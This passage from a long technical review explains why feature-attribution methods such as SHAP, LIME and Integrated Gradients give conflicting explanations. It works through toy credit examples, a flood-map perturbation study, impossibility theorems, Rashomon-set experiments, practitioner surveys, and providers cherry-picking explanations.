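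*GRANITE* illustrates both causes with the model $3X_1X_2+X_3+2X_4$. $X_2$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, so the contribution of $X_1$ averages out to 0. The pure effect of $X_1$ is 0 in every case, while its full effect is $3x_1x_2$. At $x_1=2$ and $x_2=1$, the pure effect is 0, the Shapley value is 3 and the full effect is 6. $X_4$ does not interact with any other feature, but it is correlated with $X_3$. At $x_4=1$, its pure effect is 2 under the marginal value function and about 2.76 under the conditional one, because knowing $X_4$ also gives information about $X_3$.

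The accompanying theorems show that, within this framework, explanations differ only because of interactions and dependence between features. If two explanations fill in missing features in the same way, the difference between them is a weighted sum of interaction effects. If they treat interactions in the same way but one is marginal and the other conditional, the difference comes entirely from the dependence between features. This result also suggests reducing disagreement by dividing the data into regions where both causes are weak.

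However, the framework does not cover all the conflicts that practitioners see. *GRANITE* describes explanations as consistent when there are no interactions or dependencies. The credit-account model has neither, because it has only one feature, yet the gradient and Integrated Gradients still give opposite signs. The framework works well for comparing versions of SHAP and related methods that remove features, but it does not include methods that measure the slope at a single point.

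### Errors that more computation removes

Unlike the other causes of disagreement, approximation error shrinks with more computation. Suppose the software approximates the Integrated Gradients integral in the credit-account example with a sum over equal steps, using the slope at the end of each step. One step gives −2/3, the same as Gradient\*Input. Two steps give 0, 20 steps give 0.60 and 300 steps give 0.66, close to the exact value of 2/3. Gradient\*Input and Integrated Gradients therefore disagree in this example because Gradient\*Input is equivalent to stopping after one step. More computation does not change the vanilla gradient, which stays at −1/3.

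Similarly, drawing more random samples makes an estimate more precise but does not reconcile marginal and conditional methods. In the income and rent example, a marginal estimate based on 100 randomly chosen background records would typically put the credit for income within about 0.1 of the true value of 1, and 10,000 records would bring it within about 0.01. However many records were used, the estimate would not converge to the conditional value of 0.6, so more computation would only make it clearer that the two results differ.

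Sarpong and Commey therefore advise analysts to rerun each method with more computation and compare the two results before treating a difference between methods as substantive. Checking that the attributions add up to the right total would catch the error in a one-step version of Integrated Gradients, but it would not distinguish the marginal and conditional values above, which both add up to 1.

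### How perturbation choices alone change a flood map

These choices also matter outside toy models. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, varied only the perturbations. They trained one network, a U-Net, to mark flooded areas in satellite radar images, using a dataset of about 450 hand-labelled images from 11 floods. To explain a prediction, they replaced one patch of the image at a time and measured how the probability of water changed in the rest of the area the network had marked as water. A patch counted as evidence for the prediction if the probability fell, and as evidence against it if the probability rose.

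Schlegel and Hänsch varied the size (8, 32 or 128 pixels across) and shape (squares or irregular segments that follow the image) of the patches they replaced. They replaced each patch with one of five things: the darkest value in the image channel, the average value of the background, a random value typical of the surroundings, a patch from another image, or the patch's own pixels in shuffled order. For the replacements that involve chance, they averaged several runs, so random noise probably explains little of the variation.

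The choice of replacement changed which parts of the image seemed to matter. With the darkest value, almost everything counted as evidence for the water prediction, and dry land usually counted more than the water. With the background average, water counted as evidence for the prediction in some scenes and against it in others. The random values and the patches from other images produced maps broadly similar to those from the background average, probably because most of what they inserted was also background. Shuffling the pixels produced maps that highlighted the shoreline.

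The physics of radar explains much of this. Smooth water reflects little of the signal back to the satellite and looks dark, so replacing a patch of land with the darkest value makes it look like water and is not a neutral way to remove it. Shuffling keeps the brightness of a patch but destroys its edges, so it mainly tests whether the network relies on clear boundaries. Each replacement removes different information from the image, and the resulting map shows where the network depended on that information.

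Larger patches also produced larger scores simply because they changed more of the image. A big square over a narrow river mixed the effect of the river with that of its banks, so segments that followed the river's outline could give it a different score.

Schlegel and Hänsch then tested the maps by deleting regions in order of their supposed importance and tracking the Dice score, which measures the overlap between predicted and labelled water. If a map is faithful, the score should drop early. For the darkest-value maps, the score stayed near 0.8 for a long time and collapsed only when the deletions reached the water. In some groups of scenes, that happened after 85% to 95% of the regions had been deleted. The background-average maps did much better in scenes where they ranked water first. In one such group, the score fell to about 0.3 within the first 30% of deletions. Where they ranked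 the background first, they did little better than the darkest-value maps.

The deletion test is less independent than it looks. Regions are often deleted by replacing them with random noise, but noise made the network detect water everywhere, so Schlegel and Hänsch replaced water with the average background and background with the average water. Erasing water and then measuring how much water the network detects will favour any map that ranks water first. Schlegel and Hänsch also acknowledge that the shuffled-pixel maps may have scored well in some scenes for the wrong reason. The study covers one network and one task, and the deletion test used only 44 images, but it shows that the perturbation settings can reverse an explanation even when the model, the image and the general method stay the same.

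### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, prove that it is generally impossible for a single explanation to be right in every respect. They first show that eight common methods can all be seen as fitting a simple linear model to the complex one near the input. The methods differ in what counts as near (the neighbourhood) and in how they measure the misfit (the loss).

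| Method | Neighbourhood | What the linear model has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | Vanishingly small noise added to the input | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Random noise added to the input | Slopes |
| C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous data | Random noise added to the input | Outputs |
| Gradient\*Input | The input scaled down very slightly | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | The input scaled by anything from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
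| LIME | Features switched off, with more weight on copies close to the original | Outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | Features switched off, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Single features singled out by switching | Outputs |

The theorem concerns a model $f$ and a class $\mathcal G$ of simple models that could serve as explanations. With $\ell$ for the loss, the distance between the model and the class is

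$$d(f,\mathcal G)=\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \max_{x}\ \ell(f,g,x)$$

The quantity $d(f,\mathcal G)$ is the smallest maximum error that any simple model can achieve over the whole input space. By the theorem, if an explanation fits the model closely in one neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood in which its largest error is at least $d(f,\mathcal G)$. This is because every simple model, including the explanation, has an error of at least $d(f,\mathcal G)$ at some point, and any neighbourhood that includes this point will do.

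In the credit-account model, for example, every straight line misses the curve by at least 1/6 somewhere between 0 and 2 accounts. The line with the gradient's slope of −1/3 fits very well near 2, but at 0 it predicts a score of 4/3 when the true score is 0. The line with the average slope of 1/3 is right at both 0 and 2, but it predicts that the score rises just above 2, when it actually falls.

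The theorem holds for any loss that is zero only when the explanation matches the model throughout the neighbourhood, and for any class of simple models and any first neighbourhood. The main exception is a model that is itself in the simple class. Its distance from the class is zero, so one explanation can be right everywhere.

However, the theorem does not identify where the bad neighbourhood is, so it might be far from any real applicant. It also does not prove that two particular methods will conflict on a particular case. Han and colleagues explain the disagreement problem mainly through the table above, since methods that fit the same model over different neighbourhoods with different losses will often produce different lines.

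Their experiments support this account. They used networks that predicted life expectancy from national statistics and repayment from home-equity loan records, and explained predictions for 100 test cases from each dataset. When they tested the explanations by setting features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient\*Input did best. When they tested them by adding random noise, the vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad did best. Each group did best on the test that resembled its own neighbourhood, so the ranking depended largely on the choice of test.

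### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) contains a result that sounds stronger. It concerns people who use an attribution to predict what the model would do if a feature changed, for example whether a higher income would raise an applicant's score.

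The theorems apply to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change from the baseline, and linear if it treats each feature separately whenever the model is a sum of separate effects. Bilodeau and colleagues count SHAP and Integrated Gradients as both. The conditional Shapley values worked out above are not linear in this sense, because they give 0.4 to a feature that the model $f=x_1$ does not contain. The theorems as stated therefore cover marginal SHAP but not conditional SHAP.

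A further assumption is that the baseline includes values outside the small range around the input that the user cares about, which is nearly always true. Another is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour under discussion inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models do not.

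Now suppose an analyst looks only at the attribution and has to decide whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. Let specificity be the lowest probability of a correct answer across all the models that rise, and sensitivity the lowest across all those that fall. For any complete and linear method and any decision rule, the theorem states that

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

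A coin toss scores one half on both, which meets this limit, so in the worst case the attribution is no better than guessing.

The credit-account example illustrates the idea of the proof. The curve $x-x^2/3$ and the straight line $x/3$ are both 0 at the baseline and 2/3 at $x=2$, so every complete method gives the feature an attribution of 2/3 in both models. But at $x=2$ the curve is falling and the line is rising. An analyst who sees only the attribution must treat the two models alike, and will be wrong about one of them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any two local behaviours and any attribution, as long as the assumptions hold.

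The original theorem does not support the conclusion Sarpong and Commey draw from this work, that disagreement between methods is "mathematically unavoidable". It shows that for every attribution value and every local behaviour, there is a model with that behaviour on which all complete and linear methods give the feature that value. The methods agree on this model, but their agreement does not reveal its local behaviour. The theorem would hold even if only one attribution method existed. Because it limits what complete and linear methods can reveal about a model, it gives another reason not to treat agreement as evidence that an explanation is right.

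Another of their results does concern a conflict between methods. They consider one-feature models of the form $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and a range of baselines. At $x=1$, the sign of a complete and linear attribution differs from the sign of the gradient with a probability between 1/4 and 1/2. Sign conflicts between the two kinds of method are therefore common even among these very simple models, but the calculation covers only this one family.

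The main theorem does not apply to the gradient because the gradient is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change. It does not guarantee this for larger changes. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) identifies a similar limit. An exact gradient at one point does not usefully restrict the model's values elsewhere if the model could be any polynomial, but it does if the model's gradients are smooth and bounded.

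A worst-case theorem may be too pessimistic about real models, since training might never produce the worst cases. So Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They moved one feature by up to 10% of its range and checked whether attributions predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all the tests. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

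Bilodeau and colleagues suggest answering a specific question about a model by running the model many times. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%, provided the model's output cannot change faster than a known limit. This method answers the question directly, but it takes a lot of computation for a small question.

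### Different questions, or one question with conflicting answers

The worked examples support Sarpong and Commey's view that most reported disagreement comes from comparing answers to different questions. Krishna and colleagues' agreement scores do not distinguish between causes of disagreement, so it is harder to say whether this explains most conflicts in practice.

A serious objection is that users are rarely told which question a method has answered. The bar charts for all these methods look much the same, and people often read them as predictions about what would happen if a feature changed. Sarpong and Commey themselves report published papers claiming that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by its attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on the survival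 measure. That inference fails in the credit-account model, where a baseline of 10 accounts gives an attribution of exactly 0 even though the score is falling as accounts are added.

Saying that two explanations answer different questions helps people choose between them only if they care about those questions. A lender could choose between "Does the model use rent?" and "What can we infer about the score from rent?" because both are sensible questions. Maps made with 32-pixel and 128-pixel patches also formally answer different questions, but this doesn't help a flood-response team choose between them, because the difference in patch size does not correspond to any question the team would recognise.

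Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist for reporting the choices behind an attribution, which would at least make the question explicit. Stating the question is sometimes enough to rule out a method. If a lender records bankruptcy as yes or no, a gradient describes the effect of a small change in that value, but the value can only switch between yes and no. Han and colleagues consider methods based on continuous noise, including the vanilla gradient, invalid for such features. If one of the two conflicting explanations of the denied loan came from such a method, the data scientist could set it aside without deciding which explanation looked more plausible.

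## Why equally accurate models yield different explanations

A lender that uses only one explanation method can still get conflicting reasons for a denial, because equally accurate models can rely on different features.

### The Rashomon set

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Fisher and colleagues later defined the Rashomon set, which contains every model of a given kind whose error is close to the lowest achievable. With $L(f)$ for the error of model $f$, $L^*$ for the lowest error in the class $\mathcal F$, and $\epsilon$ for the tolerance, it is

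$$\mathcal R_\epsilon=\{f\in\mathcal F : L(f)\le L^*+\epsilon\}$$

If the best model is wrong in 10% of cases and the tolerance is one percentage point, the set includes every model that is wrong in at most 11% of cases.

When features are correlated, equally accurate models can rely on different ones. Suppose standardized income and rent are almost identical for every applicant. A model that outputs income, one that outputs rent, and one that outputs their average will make nearly the same predictions. Marginal SHAP attributes the first model's predictions entirely to income, the second's entirely to rent, and the third's half to each, and all three attributions are faithful to their models.

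Random choices during training can determine which of these models a lender gets. A boosted model adds trees one at a time, each trained to correct the remaining errors. If the first tree splits on income, it captures much of the predictive information that income shares with rent, so later trees gain less from splitting on rent. A different random sample of the training data could lead the first tree to split on rent instead.

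In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) looked for this effect in 77 public datasets. They trained 20 models on each with XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, and ranked the features by their average SHAP values. In 52 of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated features swapped places in more than 10% of the models. Correlation alone was not enough to make features swap. In records of about 32,600 Lending Club loans, the order of correlated features was stable because one feature in each pair clearly mattered more.

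In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) varied further sources of randomness in neural networks one at a time. They trained groups of 100 networks. Within each group, the networks differed only in their initial weights, the order of the training data, or which neurons were randomly switched off during training. They then compared the top features of networks that predicted the same class for the same input. On three tabular datasets, changing the initial weights generally reduced the overlap in top features most, even though it often produced the smallest Rashomon sets. The number of good models therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much their explanations differ. On two image datasets, the source of randomness made less difference.

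### The explanation lottery

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared different kinds of model, or hypothesis classes, by training four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, with three random seeds. The study kept only the test cases for which all five models predicted the same class, about 68% on average. It then compared the SHAP values of every pair of models, making 93,510 comparisons in total.

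In 35.4% of them, the rank correlation between the two explanations was below 0.5, which the study calls the explanation lottery. In 18.0% it was below 0.3. The average correlation was 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

The explanations also conflicted on the features people are most likely to read. Across 20 of the datasets, 76.8% of pairs differed on at least one of the top three features. Swapping the third and fourth features is enough to count as a difference, and only 8.0% of pairs had none of their top three features in common. But some differences were substantial. On census data about income, XGBoost's main features were marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression's were education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination might investigate one model and not the other,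 although both made the same predictions for the people compared.

The models that Thackshanaramana calls prediction-equivalent share only a class label. One model could give an applicant a 51% chance of default and another 99%, so their explanations would have different probabilities to account for. The comparison between trees and logistic regression also involves slightly different explanation methods, TreeSHAP for the trees and Kernel SHAP for the regression, which can use different value functions. With LIME used for every model on five datasets, the gap in average correlation shrank from 0.261 to 0.078. Thackshanaramana attributes this to LIME's linear approximation, which makes different models look more alike. That is plausible, but using two versions of SHAP may also have widened the original gap.

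A further experiment was meant to rule out random variation in training. In what Thackshanaramana regards as the central result, pairs of XGBoost models with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000 on 20 datasets, while XGBoost and logistic regression averaged 0.369. But the XGBoost models in each pair were probably identical, which would make the perfect correlation uninformative. The study used default settings, which are to use all columns, according to the XGBoost manual, and all rows, according to Federated XGBoost's *XGBoost Parameters*, a version of the same manual. With these settings, the seed has nothing to change. Caraker and colleagues confirmed this by training 50 XGBoost models without sampling, all of which ranked the features identically.

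A comparison that included neural networks gives a better idea of how much the kind of model matters:

| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |

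Explanations conflicted more often between models of different kinds than between models of the same kind, but those of two neural networks conflicted almost as often as those of a linear model and a decision tree. The kind of model is clearly one cause of conflict, but not the only one.

### Why trees can credit interactions and linear models cannot

In a linear model, each feature adds its weight times its value, whatever the other features are. The marginal Shapley value of feature $j$ is therefore

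$$\phi_j=w_j\,(x_j-\mathbb E[X_j])$$

No other feature appears in this formula. A tree can split on education and then on experience within each branch, so the effect of education can depend on experience.

Suppose the true score is $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ is education and $x_2$ is experience, and the two are independent with an average of 0. The best linear model is $x_1+x_2$, which gives education a credit of 2 for anyone with $x_1=2$. In a tree-based model that has learned the true score, each feature gets half the credit for the product $x_1x_2$, so education's credit when $x_1=2$ is 3 for someone with $x_2=1$ and 1 for someone with $x_2=-1$.

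### Testing the theorem

Thackshanaramana bases a theorem on this difference. For models that make the same predictions, the agreement gap is the average correlation between the explanations of two tree-based models minus the average correlation between those of a tree-based model and a linear one. According to the theorem, if the true function contains any interaction, the gap is positive and more data will not remove it. If the true function is additive, meaning a sum of separate effects, the gap is supposed to be zero.

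The claim about additive functions is false. Take $f=x_1^2+x_2$, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ independent and standard normal. There is no interaction. But $x_1$ is symmetric about zero, so high and low values raise the output equally and the best straight line through them is flat. The best linear model is $1+x_2$, which ignores $x_1$. A large enough set of trees can approximate the curve. For a case with $x_1=2$ and $x_2=0.5$, the attributions are:

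| Model | Output | Credit for $x_1$ | Credit for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tree-based | 4.5 | 3 | 0.5 |

Both outputs are above the average of 1, so both models would put this case in the higher class, but the top feature differs between them. The same happens in about half of all cases.

The theorem requires the two models to agree on every case. These two do not, but adding a third feature can make them agree. Let $x_3$ be either 10 or −10 with equal probability, add it to $f$, and keep $x_1$ between −2 and 2 and $x_2$ between −1 and 1. Then $x_3$ alone determines the class in both models. They still often order $x_1$ and $x_2$ differently, while two accurate tree-based models would order them the same way.

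The other half of the theorem is also too strong. If two independent features are each 1 or −1 with equal probability and the true function is $10x_1+x_2+0.1x_1x_2$, the features interact, but too weakly to change their order. The tree-based and linear explanations always rank them the same way, so the gap is zero.

Even without the theorem, if one kind of model can represent the true function and another cannot, their explanations may keep differing however much data there is. Interactions and curved effects can both cause this. The measured differences between trees and linear models do not depend on the theorem either, but an analyst cannot tell from them how much of the gap comes from interactions. Adding squared terms to the linear model is one way to investigate. In the first example, adding $x_1^2$ would remove the conflict entirely.

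### A reliability score for individual predictions

The study also proposes a score for how far an explanation depends on the choice of model. For a case $x$ and $k$ models that predict the same class, the Explanation Reliability Score is the average rank correlation over all pairs of their explanations:

$$R(x)=\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\rho\bigl(\phi_{M_i}(x),\phi_{M_j}(x)\bigr)$$

If two tree-based models correlate at 0.9, and a linear model correlates with them at 0.4 and 0.2, $R(x)$ is 0.5. Thackshanaramana suggests reporting an explanation confidently when $R(x)$ is above 0.7, treating it as tentative between 0.5 and 0.7, and not treating any single explanation as definitive below 0.5.

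The study tested the score by calculating it from four of the five models and checking whether the fifth agreed. The fifth model agreed in 89.2% of cases with a score above 0.7 and in 34.1% of cases with a score below 0.5. The score therefore distinguished well between stable and unstable cases, but the thresholds were chosen using the same datasets, so they may work less well on others.

The result also depends on which models the analyst includes. Four of the five models in the study were tree-based, and tree-based models tend to agree, so a lender could raise its scores by adding more of them. Because the score is an average, it can also hide a conflict about the main reason. On COMPAS, for defendants whom both models rated high risk, XGBoost ranked prior convictions first and logistic regression ranked age first. The paper reports a correlation of 0.30 for one such defendant, but its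 printed weights imply about 0.6. At 0.6, the defendant would not count as a lottery case even though the top reason changed.

### Agreement as a warning about the data

Researchers often use explanations to learn about the world rather than about a model. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 papers, mostly from business research, that used SHAP or LIME. By its count, 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about relationships in the data, such as which features of a phone customers prefer. The figure was 16.1% in leading journals.

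To find out when such conclusions are safe, they simulated 81 datasets from known formulas, varying the number of features, the correlations between them, and the numbers of curved effects and interactions. For each dataset, they collected ten of the best models, with accuracies within 3% of one another. In one dataset with 20 features, the same feature ranked first in one model and eleventh in another. Across all datasets, a feature's rank typically varied by about 10% of the number of features.

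Wang and colleagues then tested whether agreement within this sample of the Rashomon set indicated how closely an explanation matched the true formula. They measured agreement on explanations by the rank correlation of overall feature importance, and agreement on predictions by how often two models predicted the same class. The table shows how strongly each kind of agreement correlated with getting the importance ranking and the direction of effects right.

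| Explanation method | What the models agree on | Correct importance ranking | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Explanations | 0.792 | 0.326 |
| SHAP | Predictions | 0.088 | 0.344 |
| LIME | Explanations | 0.695 | 0.217 |
| LIME | Predictions | 0.023 | 0.131 |

Agreement on SHAP explanations accounts for about 63% of the variation in how accurate the importance rankings were (0.792 squared), but only about 11% of the variation in how accurate the directions of effects were, as expected from a measure that ignores signs. The measure is therefore a useful warning for a researcher who wants to know which features matter most, but a weak one for somebody who wants to know whether bankruptcy raises or lowers the risk of default.

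Disagreement is also more informative than agreement. When equally accurate models rank features differently, at most one ranking can be right about the world, but matching rankings may all contain the same error. For example, ten linear models fitted to $x_1^2+x_2$ would all give $x_1$ very little importance. An analyst who also tried trees would find that the linear models were less accurate and exclude them, so comparing rankings works best with several kinds of model.

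### Explaining the deployed model or the world

The reason a lender's model turned down an applicant depends on that model alone, so a low $R(x)$ is not a good reason to withhold a faithful explanation from her, although Thackshanaramana suggests sending such cases to human review. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) argues that explanations should highlight the differences between competing models. With such explanations, a lender could reject a model that relies on marital status and use an equally accurate one that does not.

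Other equally accurate models matter to a researcher who wants to know what causes or predicts default. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set. If a model that uses income and one that uses rent fit the data equally well, explaining either model more accurately will not settle which feature matters in the world. That takes further evidence, such as an experiment or data in which income and rent vary separately.

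Some questions about a lender's decisions also concern models other than the one it currently uses. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications in which five kinds of income, including salary and bonuses, were correlated, and trained 25 XGBoost models. Of the 6,602 applicants who were denied, 43.2% would have received a different top reason from at least one of the models. Consensus rankings across models can show which reasons are interchangeable, but they may not match the model that made the decision. A denied applicant may need both the consensus ranking and an explanation of that model, because the lender could retrain its model before she applies again. She might raise her salary in response to the first explanation, but the new model might give more weight to her bonus.

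## How practitioners choose between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues followed their interviews with an online study of how people choose between conflicting explanations. The 25 participants compared pairs of explanations and said which they would rely on.

### The online study

Thirteen participants were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, and 12 were data scientists or engineers at three US technology and finance companies. Twelve of the 25 had also taken part in the interviews, so the two studies are not independent.

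Each participant saw five pairs of bar charts. Both charts in a pair explained the same prediction by the neural network trained on COMPAS, and the instructions asked participants to assume that the network had correctly rated the defendant as high risk. Participants thought that the two explanations mostly disagreed in 50% of responses and completely disagreed in 18%, which makes 68% together. This does not show how often explanations conflict in general, because the researchers deliberately picked cases with high disagreement. (An appendix has them picking the cases with the highest rank correlation, which would have had the opposite effect and is probably a slip.)

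Participants who saw less than complete agreement then chose one of the two explanations or "it depends". "It depends" made up 38% of the answers. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the conflicts that included it and Gradient\*Input in only 7.0%. If they had spread their choices evenly, they would have picked each method in about 31% of its conflicts. Each method appeared in only about 40 conflicts, so 7.0% is about three choices.

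Three kinds of reason accounted for most of the choices:

| Reason for the choice | All | Academia | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method has a better theory or a newer paper | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| The explanation fits intuition better | 32% | 40% | 26% |
| LIME and SHAP are the methods for tabular data | 23% | 7.5% | 26% |

The figures in the last row are inconsistent. The two groups were nearly the same size, so 7.5% and 26% should average about 17%, not 23%. The difference between academia and industry on this point is therefore uncertain.

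People who answered "it depends" wanted more information, trusted neither explanation, or would have asked an expert. One said the choice depended on whether they wanted to compare the defendant with a baseline or to understand the model's behaviour close to this case. That is a better answer than any of the three common reasons because it bases the choice on what the person wants to know. The same distinction was the basis for choosing between Integrated Gradients and the gradient in the earlier credit-account example.

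### Where the 86% comes from

The version of the study published in 2024 states that 86% of the participants used ad hoc rules or were unsure how to resolve disagreements. This often-quoted figure describes 14 people. Of the 25 participants, 20 had used explanation methods in their work, and 19 of those answered the questions about it. Fourteen of the 19 had met conflicting explanations at work. (Three of the other five said they had not really paid attention to the issue.)

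Seven of the 14 practitioners (50%) used personal rules, such as picking a favourite method or one that was easy to implement. Five (36%) had no clear way to decide. These 12 people are 86% of the 14 but 48% of everyone in the study. The other two (14%) mentioned metrics such as fidelity, though one of them said only that they might try a metric.

Even if the 14 had been a random sample of practitioners, the 95% confidence interval would run from 57% to 98%. The result is good evidence that many people who encounter these conflicts have no principled way to resolve them, but not that the share is close to 86%.

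*Reducing Labeling Effort in Architecture Technical Debt Detection through Active Learning* (2026) reports a smaller, more recent comparison that addresses a different question. Ten software researchers rated LIME and SHAP explanations of a model for detecting design shortcuts likely to cause trouble later. They gave LIME higher average scores for fairness (3.80 against 3.20) and causality (4.10 against 3.10), and SHAP a slightly higher one for informativeness (3.50 against 3.30). The strong preference for SHAP in the COMPAS study may therefore not carry over to other people and tasks. The causality scores are also a reason not to treat ratings as evidence of correctness, since neither method establishes causation.

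### Choosing by theory or recency

A method's theory is a good reason to choose it if the theory bears on the question being asked. One participant in the COMPAS study distrusted the gradient because it might hold only very close to the input, a sound objection for anyone interested in larger changes. Others preferred Integrated Gradients because its paper seemed more rigorous and had axioms. But the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues applies to Integrated Gradients, so the axioms do not make the method a reliable guide to how a higher income would change an applicant's score.

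Recency is a weaker guide to choosing a method. The papers that introduced SHAP, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad all appeared in 2017, so practitioners cannot use recency to choose among them. A newer method may also improve on an older one only for certain data. Some participants chose SmoothGrad because they saw it as an improved version of the gradient method, but an academic participant thought it applied mainly to images, not tabular data.

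### Choosing by habit

The habit of using LIME and SHAP for tabular data makes some sense, since gradient methods do not work on decision trees. But the COMPAS model was a neural network, so all six methods were available. The habit also does not help practitioners choose when LIME and SHAP conflict.

A quarter of those who chose KernelSHAP said that they were more familiar with it. Familiarity and good documentation reduce the risk of using a method wrongly, but a method's popularity is the same for every defendant, so it can't indicate whether the explanation for a particular defendant is faithful. Popular methods can also have systematic faults. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) tested whether the quality of explanations differed by gender across many combinations of model, dataset and quality measure. It found substantial, statistically significant differences in 59% of the combinations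 for SHAP and 57% for LIME, compared with 51% for Gradient\*Input, which participants in the COMPAS study almost never chose. The gap is modest, and all six methods tested did badly.

The best method also depends on which property the user needs. In *ProfileXAI* (2025), SHAP's explanations had high fidelity but were less stable and used about eight features. Anchor, which explains a prediction with a short rule, typically used three or four. According to the paper, LIME offered the best balance. A practitioner who always uses SHAP accepts its lower stability and longer explanations without considering whether fidelity matters more to the user.

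Practitioners often rely on habit for a method's settings and built-in checks too. LIME can report how well its linear model fits the altered copies of the input, and a user might be reassured by a good fit. But when *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* compared several ways of sorting numerical features into bins, the fit score stayed almost constant even though the attributions differed, so a user could not have relied on it to choose among the versions.

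One advantage of habit over the other rules is that practitioners who always use the same method and settings have chosen them before seeing the explanation, so the result cannot influence their choice.

### Choosing by intuition

Practitioners who choose the explanation that looks right are selecting for plausibility. The software researchers who compared LIME and SHAP applied much the same standard when they said that an explanation's usefulness often depended on whether the highlighted features were relevant. The plausible explanation may well be the faithful one if the model works as the expert expects, but choosing this way tends to hide any fault in the model.

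Suppose a lender's model relies heavily on postcode when it should not, and each of five explanation methods has an independent 60% chance of listing postcode among the top features. The chance that at least one method leaves it out is

$$1-0.6^5\approx 0.92$$

An analyst who runs all five methods and keeps the most sensible-looking explanation will therefore usually keep one that conceals the problem. With a single method, the chance would have been 40%. The increase would be smaller with real methods because they are not independent, but choosing this way from more methods is still more likely to mislead the analyst, even though it looks more careful.

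One COMPAS participant noticed that Gradient\*Input treated only age and race as important and thought this might be a sign of biased data. The pattern could also come from the method itself, because Gradient\*Input gives no credit to any feature with a value of 0, such as the number of prior crimes of a first-time defendant. Comparing the chart with a more plausible one cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Changing the defendant's recorded race and running the model again would at least show whether race affects this prediction. Intuition here justifies investigating the model but not discarding the explanation.

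An explanation can make people more confident without making them more accurate, so feeling more confident after reading one is not a good reason to trust it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. The AI's answer made them more accurate but not more confident. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 but did not improve their accuracy.

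### When the chooser has an interest in the answer

In the cases so far, the person choosing between explanations has wanted the truth about the model. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) call such situations cooperative in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. A data scientist debugging a company's own model benefits from several explanations and has no reason to prefer a flattering one. A bank is in an adversarial situation when it explains a refusal to an applicant who may challenge it, because if the explanation exposes a fault, the applicant could use it against the bank.

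Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model generally has no unique true reason for a decision, even within the limited information it works with. The provider can therefore choose among methods, settings, reference data and similarly accurate models, and defend each choice as reasonable. For a common type of model trained on German Credit, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant, each describing a change that would have reversed the decision, such as a higher income.

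In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) suggest that a provider might choose the explanation that helps it avoid liability, promote a belief or make money. For example, a recruiter could tell rejected candidates that knowing a programming language would have got them an interview, and show an advertisement for a course beside the explanation. The explanation could be technically correct without being the most useful one for the candidate. The paper describes possible scenarios and does not measure how often companies behave this way.

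*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented case to show how the choice of explanation can harm the person who receives it. A lender tells a rejected woman that she would have got the loan with a higher income and two more years of work. She waits two years, applies again and succeeds. But the model would also have accepted her the first time if her recorded gender had been male. The lender had said that it preferred explanations with the fewest changes. By that standard, it should have given her the gender explanation, which involves one change instead of two.

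Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking relative to such a stated preference. Let $\mathcal E(x)$ be all the explanations that the permitted models and methods can produce for case $x$, ranked by the provider's true criterion. An explanation $e$ is cherry-picked if

$$\operatorname{rank}_x(e)>1$$

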